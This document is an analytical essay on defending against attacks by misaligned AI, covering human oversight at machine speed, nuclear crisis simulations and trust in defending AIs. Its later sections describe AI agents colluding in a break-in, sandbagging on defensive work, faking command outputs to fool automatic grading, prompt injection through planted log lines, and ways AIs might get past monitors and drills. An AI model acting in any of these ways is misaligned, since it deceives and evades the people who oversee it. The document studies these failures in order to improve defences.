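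A human check matters most when the machine is wrong, but people are bad at noticing its errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the results don't show how often doctors err with a real product.

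Defenders also have to decide quickly. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both photos showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated recognition system, which was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and could change their own answer. The system's answer helped most when people had only two seconds. But on average, people with the system did worse than the system alone, so they must have rejected some of its correct answers. Hua and colleagues expected people to accept more wrong answers under time pressure, but found no significant difference. Each person saw only six wrong answers in total, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

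People can catch a larger share of dangerous actions when they have fewer actions to review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard program that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. At the catch rates of Anthropic's testers, a fresh reviewer would stop 17 per cent of the dangerous actions they see, while one working through five hundred would average about 6 per cent. The shorter list is therefore safer if it includes the dangerous action more than about a third of the time.

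It also helps to ask people to approve something they will read. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it proposed but only 3 per cent of individual requests. A manager may therefore do more good by approving one containment plan than its thirty separate steps. Attackers could still try to wear the manager down with harmless requests, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that researchers at Google DeepMind expect such attacks.

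### A veto that comes too late

A supervisor with a veto over a defending AI's actions can run out of time to use it, just as a missile crew can. People take five or six seconds even to compare two photos. In that time, an AI that isolates ten machines a second will have disconnected 50 or 60.

The company can get the veto back by slowing the AI down. If the AI isolates 20 machines at a time and pauses for two minutes between batches, the supervisor can step in, but the last machines wait 18 minutes. For actions that are easy to undo, such as isolating laptops, it makes more sense to let the AI finish and have a person check afterwards.

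Supervisors also get worse at the job the less they have to do. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine handles by itself, the less practice its operator has when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. A security team that steps in only for the worst attack of the year would have little practice at handling attacks by hand. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors and making them keep up their skills, which takes up working time that automation was supposed to save.

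### Rules that send the decision back

People who set rules before an attack have time to think, but they may avoid deciding. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an AI agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and the third set rules in advance for things like spending money or deleting files. Each rule was "allow", "ask" or "never".

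The group with rules stopped the smallest share of unwanted actions, about 40 per cent. That was 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 less than the automated reviewer. Of the 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", which sent the decision back to the user during the day. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

People who approved each action did far better here than Anthropic's testers, possibly because they saw only 18 requests and many of those were suspicious. But the result for rules is a warning to the company in the Saturday break-in. If its rule for the customer database is "ask the manager", it still has to wait for the manager to wake up.

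Even firm rules cover only situations that somebody foresaw. If a company's rules fit 95 per cent of past attacks, an attacker who learns the rules will choose an attack from the other 5 per cent. The company therefore needs a default response to attacks that match no rule, such as disconnecting the affected machine from the network for an hour and paging someone.

### How two defences could start a "flash war"

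Rules that are sensible for one defender can be dangerous when two automated defences meet. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen worked out why a textbook about flies was on sale on Amazon for $23.7 million. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper, while the other seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent, though neither seller wanted to charge millions. Starting from $100, it takes 52 rounds to reach that price, which is more than seven weeks at one round a day but less than nine minutes at one round every ten seconds.

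Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, fears that armed forces could get into the same kind of loop, which he calls a "flash war". Suppose country A's defending AI answers each intrusion by breaking into the server it came from, with 0.9 times the force of the intrusion. Country B's AI sees this as an attack and answers with 1.3 times the force of A's response. Each round is then 17 per cent stronger than the last, even though A always uses less force than it received. The exchange would die down only if A responded with less than 0.77 times the force of each attack. A misaligned AI could start the exchange by attacking A from a hacked server in B, and each government would blame the other.

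A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone, but CNAS (2018) points out that battlefields have no such circuit breakers. One side can still limit the damage on its own. If A's AI never exceeds a certain level of force without a person's approval, B's AI will never respond with more than 1.3 times that level. But a deliberate attacker who learns the limit will know when A has to slow down to wait for approval.

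Scharre told 80,000 Hours that it might be several decades before large-scale war moved too fast for people. Missiles and ships take time to travel, which gives people some time to think. An exchange of attacks between computer networks has no such delay, and it could lead to a slower, physical war. If the exchange happened to disable part of a country's missile warning system, that country might think a nuclear strike was coming.

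### Language models in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how language models behave in a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, and could lie about it.

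Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that meant giving something up. When one side made a nuclear threat or used a nuclear weapon, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A fast attack also imposes a deadline on defenders, so a defensive model that seems cautious in unhurried tests may not be cautious during an attack.

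Payne also built in random accidents that made an action more extreme than the model had chosen, and the opponent saw only the resulting action. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. Both times that GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, an accident had caused the last step, while Gemini once chose all-out nuclear war deliberately.

The games are weak evidence of how often a model would recommend a nuclear attack to a real government. There were only 21 of them, the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, and the models were playing to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, used a different design and found much lower rates. It asked eight models for a single decision in each of 151 scenarios written by experts. In the 76 scenarios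 about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, and an actual strike in less than 2 per cent.

The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Officials who ask an AI adviser only once could therefore get advice that would change if they asked again. They could reduce this problem by asking twenty times and comparing the answers.

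*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in the same simulated crisis and changed only the language. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused when asked directly about a nuclear strike but took part once the researchers presented it as an academic game. A refusal in testing is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse a differently worded request.

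None of these three studies had people play the same scenarios as the models, so they can't show whether models are more dangerous than officials. An earlier study that Payne cites compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive.

### RAND's simulated National Security Council

RAND ran an exercise four times, starting in spring 2025, in which people made the decisions. A total of 50 participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

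In the first half, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible, and what participants wanted to do depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan | Enemy |
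| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks around the world as quickly as possible | Essential partner |

Participants had to know who was behind the attack before they could choose a strategy, because the United States can't prepare for war with China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it and were taking over factories. A government that had spent that week mobilising against China would have antagonised the country whose help it now needed most.

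The exercise is better evidence about what officials would need to know than about which response would work. Each run took two hours, and the organisers told participants who the attacker was. In reality, identifying the attacker might take much longer than a week, particularly if the AI had tried to make the attack look Chinese.

Participants did find some "no-regret" responses, which make sense whoever the attacker is. They included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Local containment of this kind is a good candidate for delegation, because a machine can cut off an infected server without knowing who infected it. Decisions about whom to blame and whether to retaliate are better left to people, because they depend on evidence from outside the network and a mistake could start a war.

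It is harder to say whether people can oversee infrastructure shutdowns at machine speed. Participants in every run wanted to disconnect vulnerable systems, but they didn't know which ones were most at risk, whether the government could shut them down, or how much harm that would do to the public. In two runs they also disagreed about whether to ask civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, because some feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis. People should make these decisions, and they can prepare by listing the systems, agreeing on procedures with the owners and building backups.

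People also need a safe way to give orders. Participants in one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so it could block a request for approval or fake the answer. Requiring a person's consent therefore offers no protection if the consent travels over a network that the attacker controls.

### What governments have promised

Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

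In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). In its own account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). But Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

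Taken literally, Bessent's first sentence would ban a future AI-controlled ship's gun from firing at a missile by itself, while the second would allow it. Neither defines what counts as being involved, and an officer who clicks "approve" after two seconds might count. It is also unclear whether a cyberattack counts as a major military action. Even a detailed treaty would be hard to verify, because an army can switch a weapon from manual to automatic in a moment. The promise also concerns armed forces, but private companies own many of the networks that a misaligned AI would attack.

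A way for the two governments to talk might help more against a rogue AI than the promise would. Participants in all four of RAND's runs wanted a back channel to China. Axios reported that the United States announced a channel for AI incidents after an earlier summit in September 2026. Either government could use it to say within hours that an attack wasn't its own, though this would help only if the other believed it.

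### The case for waiting and the case for delegating

People who favour slower defence can argue that a mistaken response may be much worse than a late one. A company with good backups can recover from many attacks, but a war can't be undone. A person who hesitates can also stop two machines from reacting to each other, much as Petrov stopped a false nuclear alarm from going further in 1983. Scharre adds that soldiers can follow a vague order, such as to defend themselves without starting a war, and doubts that AI would understand the consequences in the same way. If no machine has the power to shut down a country's networks, a misaligned AI also can't take over that power.

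Supporters of delegation can cite Robert Work, the former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. A defender that always waits for a person will lose to any attacker who finishes first, and waiting may gain it little, since Anthropic's testers stopped only one dangerous command in seven. Refusing to delegate may also fail to keep people in charge, because an institution that is losing might hand control to its AI during the attack, without the limits and tests it could have prepared beforehand.

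The case for delegating decisions to AI is strongest for local containment, where minutes matter and people can undo most mistakes. It is much weaker for retaliation, because a government can't sensibly strike back before it knows who attacked. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face's production systems. During those nine days, a machine that could retaliate in a second would have had no known target, or would have hit the wrong one.

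For infrastructure, neither waiting for human approval nor letting a machine act alone is clearly better. Waiting an hour could let an attacker spread through a power grid, and a mistaken shutdown could kill people in hospitals. Operators could let a machine disconnect one district for fifteen minutes, after checking that its hospitals have backup power. An official on duty would then decide whether to extend the cut and send the order over a line that doesn't run through the network under attack.

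## Whether the defending AI can be trusted

The official who decides whether to extend a power cut relies on the AI that made the first cut to report what is happening in the network. That report is worth little if the AI is disloyal or the attacker has fooled it.

On the night of the Saturday break-in, the company's defending AI could have failed it in four ways:

- It shares the intruder's misalignment, because similar training produced both. It notices the stolen login and does nothing, because it too wants AI systems to escape people's control.
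- It colludes with the intruder. Their aims differ, but the intruder promises it space on the rented servers if it keeps quiet.
- It has quietly done poor work. In June the company asked it to find old accounts, and it checked half of them and reported that it had finished.
- The intruder deceives it. A line in the forgotten server's log says that IT staff are testing the backups, so the AI closes the alert.

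In every case, the engineer learns at nine o'clock that the database was stolen, and finds no warning. The cause matters because the remedies differ. A second AI might have found the accounts that the first one skipped, but the same line in the log could have fooled both.

### When both sides come from similar training

An attack by one misaligned AI is evidence that the defender's AI may be misaligned too, so the rate at which such models usually turn out to be misaligned understates the risk. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a flaw in common training methods has made every leading model misaligned, and that otherwise each model has an independent 5 per cent chance of being misaligned. The chance that any one model is misaligned is then just under 10 per cent. Once one model turns out to be misaligned, the chance for each of the others rises to about 54 per cent.

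Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the July attack, describes a military version of this problem in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Armies may come to depend on AI to protect them from other armies' AI, and developers will probably train all these systems in broadly similar ways. If the American and Chinese systems are both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differ. Cotra writes that if one company's AI gets far ahead of all others, we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". She adds that an obedient AI could betray a government that relied on it, if the developer had trained it to obey the developer's chief executive instead.

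Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised a related objection in the discussion below Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin. In AI 2027, all the best AIs have joined one coalition by the time of the attack, so the filters, sensors and security software that Buterin proposes would have to come from the AIs they are meant to stop. If one of these defences were a serious obstacle to a takeover, the AIs could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Demski doubts that more competition would solve this, because even hundreds of leading developers would use similar methods and data, and training an AI on another AI's output can already make it behave like that AI.

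Davidson replied that an AI that withholds such work risks being caught, for example when people compare its ideas with human experts' list of the 50 most promising defences. Training it to stop holding back might also remove its misalignment.

If an honest AI misses five of the experts' 50 ideas on average, and a disloyal one also leaves out the two that would stop its takeover, the disloyal AI misses about seven. But an honest AI would miss seven or more about 23 per cent of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of disloyalty. The test is much better if the experts already know which two ideas matter most, because an honest AI would miss both only about 1 per cent of the time.

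Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on what matters most. He argues that if OpenAI's leaders cared a lot about preventing concentrations of power, they would be pioneering better ways to govern their company and lobbying to make them compulsory. Their failure to do so might look suspicious, but few people treat it as proof of bad intentions, because there is no consensus that they should. A misaligned AI could benefit from the same lack of consensus.

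Finnveden thought the comparison depended on who was applying the pressure. A few non-profits couldn't change OpenAI much, but the US government and most of civil society together probably could, and a developer's power over its own AI is closer to the second case. That power helps only if the developer is suspicious enough to use it, and in AI 2027 the leaders trust their AI.

### Poor work that nobody notices

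An AI can avoid defensive work without refusing it, by doing it badly. Suppose a model completes 16 per cent of a set of difficult coding tasks when the instructions describe them as ordinary programming, but only 10 per cent when the instructions describe the same tasks as defensive work.

A customer would find such a gap hard to detect. Confirming it by the usual statistical standards takes about 490 graded items under each description, or nearly 1,000 in total. A company that uses the model only for defence has no second set of results to compare. If the model completes 10 per cent of some difficult tasks, the company may attribute the low rate to the difficulty of the tasks.

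A model might hold back like this without wanting to help attackers. It could have ethical doubts about some defensive jobs, such as writing a working attack to test a patch, or shutting down another AI. If it refuses openly during an attack, the company at least knows to find another model, as Hugging Face did in July, but if it only pretends to try, the company doesn't know that it needs one.

OpenAI has tested its models for the opposite fault, doing more than they are allowed to. After the Hugging Face attack, it built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. A company choosing a defender could not use this test to find out whether a model holds back on defensive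 work.

Astra's perfect score also warrants some caution, because the model often recognises when it is being tested. The news site Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, concluded that this made its own tests of Astra less useful. Tests for sabotage should therefore also measure how well a model can tell a test from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models for both sabotage and this ability by having them work as research assistants in a simulated AI company.

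### The dispute over collusion

An AI that does poor work may leave gaps that another AI could find, but this check fails if the second AI covers for the first.

Yudkowsky expects very capable AIs to cooperate with one another. He imagines twenty AIs, all much smarter than people, that would each do better if they cooperated than if they betrayed one another. He thinks it is arrogant for people to believe they can get the AIs to choose betrayal anyway. Each AI could work out how the others reason and cooperate with those it expects to cooperate in return. People couldn't join because they can't predict the AIs' reasoning well enough.

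AIs with different aims might still collude against people. Suppose two AIs each want to control the world. If they expose each other, people switch both off and neither gets anything. If they remove people first and then toss a coin for control, each has a 50 per cent chance of getting everything. An AI would be indifferent between these outcomes only if it found the other's victory as bad as its own would be good. Finnveden's argument requires only this much common interest, though he also worries about misaligned AIs sharing the gains of a takeover.

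Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can prevent AIs from colluding by choosing the right conditions. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he asks which conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely selfish superintelligence. His main case is a set of AIs that only answer questions. To deceive people, they would all have to give compatible false answers, and a single true answer could expose them. Drexler wants many systems that differ in design and knowledge, have narrow tasks, and have few ways to communicate with each other.

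How much the systems differ matters more than how many there are. If ten systems each have an independent 80 per cent chance of going along with a lie, all ten will go along with it only about 11 per cent of the time. That rises to 80 per cent if they are copies of one model that all react identically. Independent systems would also have to settle on the same lie, which is difficult if they can't communicate.

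Yudkowsky accepts that people might build fairly weak AIs that don't cooperate with one another, but asks how those AIs would stop a much stronger one that arrives six months later. Drexler answers that the weaker AIs can design defences, plan, and run mock attacks before the stronger AI exists, using far more physical resources than it will have. Buterin argues similarly for installing filters and sensors early, and both proposals face the problem of getting people to install the defences.

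Yudkowsky also dislikes having AIs spy on each other, because they would have to become good at reasoning about deception. He would prefer one AI that thinks only about a single engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to think about minds. That might work for designing an air filter, but it wouldn't work for guarding a network, because the AI would have to work out what an intruder is trying to hide.

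Much of the dispute over whether a defending AI can be trusted depends on the AI's job. A company could send each alert to fresh copies of several different models that have no memory of earlier alerts and can't talk to one another. An AI that manages the response for a whole weekend needs memory and contact with other systems, so it has more opportunities to collude.

### Whether one AI would side with people against another

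Even a selfish AI might help people if they offered it more than the other AIs did. In the same discussion below Kokotajlo's reply, the commenter GideonF imagined three misaligned AIs that could overthrow humanity and each take a third of the universe. One of them might gain more by helping people defeat the other two in return for 80 per cent of the universe. If the AI cares only about its expected share, it should accept when the deal is at least about 42 per cent as likely to succeed as the takeover.

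Ruthenis objected that people couldn't enforce such a deal or check that the AI meant to keep it, so the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them. Ruthenis added that if people asked the AI for tools to verify its promise, it would give them tools that secretly didn't work. Finnveden agreed that collusion wasn't certain, but doubted that people would offer the AI enough.

These objections are strong against a deal over the universe but weaker against a reward for a warning, because people can investigate a warning without trusting the AI's motives. If an AI reports that another has taken over a certain server, an engineer can inspect that server. But somebody has to make the offer and give the AI a way to accept it, and the warning has to be simple enough for people to check.

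### What the July agents did about one another

Wijk and colleagues report how real agents behaved without such an offer. They counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began. More than 90 per cent of them quickly joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly.

Their report describes one agent that refused outright because it recognised that another agent was uploading malicious datasets. A different agent kept using its stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. An agent also proposed using a hacked system to email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of a person to get access, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that vetoed it had apparently found the way into Hugging Face, so an AI's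 refusal to do one harmful thing is weak evidence that it will refuse another.

No agent warned a person. The researchers searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. One agent thought it wasn't its task to report exposed credentials. Others saw no easy way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. Some raised concerns on the message board instead, treating it as the proper authority.

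If each of the 700 attackers had had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of warning someone, there would have been a 97 per cent chance of at least one warning. But about 95 per cent of the agents ran on a single research model, and they had similar tasks and a shared way to communicate, so they were far from independent. Almost none of Drexler's conditions held, so the attack is a poor test of his proposal, though it does give good reason to take those conditions seriously.

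Some agents risked ruining their own tasks to run experiments whose results might help the group. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little time left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated to end its run early for an experiment, but gave in when others urged it to. But helping peers was rarely the main reason for joining the attack. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, an AI classifier found that 97 wanted information about the marking system and 21 wanted to help other agents. Many had several motives.

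A defending AI would probably do better than these agents. Nobody had asked them to guard anything, they had no obvious way to report a problem, and many were stuck on impossible tasks that the attack seemed likely to help with. One researcher noted that their training had taught them to collaborate with other agents in some situations. A company can tell its AI to report intruders and can give it a direct way to contact the security team. But during a real attack, the intruders may run on the same model as the defender and send it messages, and a quarter of the 100 agents joined the attack at least partly because another agent had given them a job.

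### Deceiving a loyal defender

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the data it examines as text, and it can confuse the two. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in data that the model will read, such as an email, a file name or a log entry. If the log of a hacked server contains "close this alert", a model may obey it, whereas a human analyst would wonder who had written it.

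Planted text can also mislead without giving an order. During the July attack, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, and described it as temporary network diagnostics. When Wijk and colleagues later had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the transcript, its summary didn't make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the case and wrote that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. The researchers found that Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

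They saw no specific case of Sol lying but couldn't rule it out. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on Sol, and reading about agents that colluded might have made Sol more likely to collude too. A misleading summary alone may not show whether the AI that wrote it was deceived, careless or disloyal.

An intruder can also falsify the records. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain commands whose recorded results an agent had altered. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" seems to have printed "SPOOFTEST", because the agent had secretly run something else. The fakes the researchers found were small and obvious, and were meant to fool the automatic marking. But the search missed at least one known case, and skilful fakes would be harder to find. The researchers had six days to look. A defending AI that has to act within a minute needs a second source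 of evidence that the intruder can't alter.

Attacking AIs are vulnerable to deception too. Anyone could post on the agents' message board under any name. On 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action it hadn't intended. About half an hour later, agents began to sign messages with cryptographic keys, which let readers check who had sent them. By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted keys and signed 429 messages, though one seems to have acted on a signed order without checking the signature. Defenders could exploit such gaps by planting false messages, but they might have only half an hour before the attackers adapted. Defenders could also use signatures from the start, so that an intruder can't pose as one of the company's own AIs.

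### Using different models

Using defending AIs from several developers is an obvious precaution, but how much it helps depends on why models become misaligned. In the earlier example, a single defender has a 54 per cent chance of being misaligned once another model has attacked. If the company uses three models from different developers, the chance that all three are misaligned is still 51 per cent, because the flaw in common training methods affects them all. Without a shared flaw, that chance would be about 0.1 per cent.

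A company should therefore care more about how differently its suppliers train their models than about how many suppliers it has. Outsiders may find these differences hard to judge. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents have set up improvised message boards, so that habit, at least, isn't limited to OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 in July gave it a model from a different developer than the attackers', but only by accident.

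Planned Obsolescence points out that customers have a real choice only if several developers stay at about the same level, but a close race leaves each of them less time to make its AI safe. Cotra would instead require developers to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to put obeying the law above obeying the company, with outsiders checking both. Selling internal models would help defenders whose AI is too weak, but not if the model on sale was the misaligned one.

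Where a company does have two different models, it has to decide what happens when they disagree. The figures here assume that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being disloyal:

| Rule | Chance that disloyalty can block a needed response | Chance that disloyalty can cause a harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| Either AI can act alone | 1% | 19% |
| Both must agree | 19% | 1% |

The company should let either AI raise an alarm or isolate a laptop, because doing so by mistake does little harm and missing a real threat is dangerous. Any action that could do serious damage should require both AIs to approve it. If the two models share a flaw, the 1 per cent figures greatly understate the risk.

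### Limiting and checking the AI

Limiting the defending AI's authority, for example by letting it isolate at most 20 laptops, reduces the harm from misuse even if nobody knows why the AI has failed. But it doesn't help if the AI ignores an intruder. Cutting off communication between AIs is also difficult. The July agents used an ordinary tool for fetching software as a message board. Wijk and colleagues found that they also left messages in the names of web pages they requested and shared files through Hugging Face datasets.

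People can rely on some work without trusting the AI that did it. An engineer can run a known attack against a patched program to see whether it still works, and a proof checker can reject a faulty proof. A company can also plant harmless flaws in its own software and count how many the AI reports. If the AI usually reports 45 out of 50 and one month reports 30, the company should investigate. This test could expose a general drop in effort, but it would miss an AI that conceals only the one flaw it needs for a takeover, because that AI would still report the usual 45.

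A report that nothing is wrong is much harder to check. The company can hire people to break in at unannounced times, using the same methods as real intruders, and see whether the AI warns anyone. If there are ten such drills for every real attack and the AI can't tell them apart, an AI that ignores an intruder has a 91 per cent chance of exposing itself. The drills should discourage a disloyal AI from helping with an ordinary break-in, but they are less likely to discourage one that is waiting for a takeover. No company can stage a convincing collapse of the world's power grids and governments, so the AI could behave perfectly in every drill until a real takeover began.
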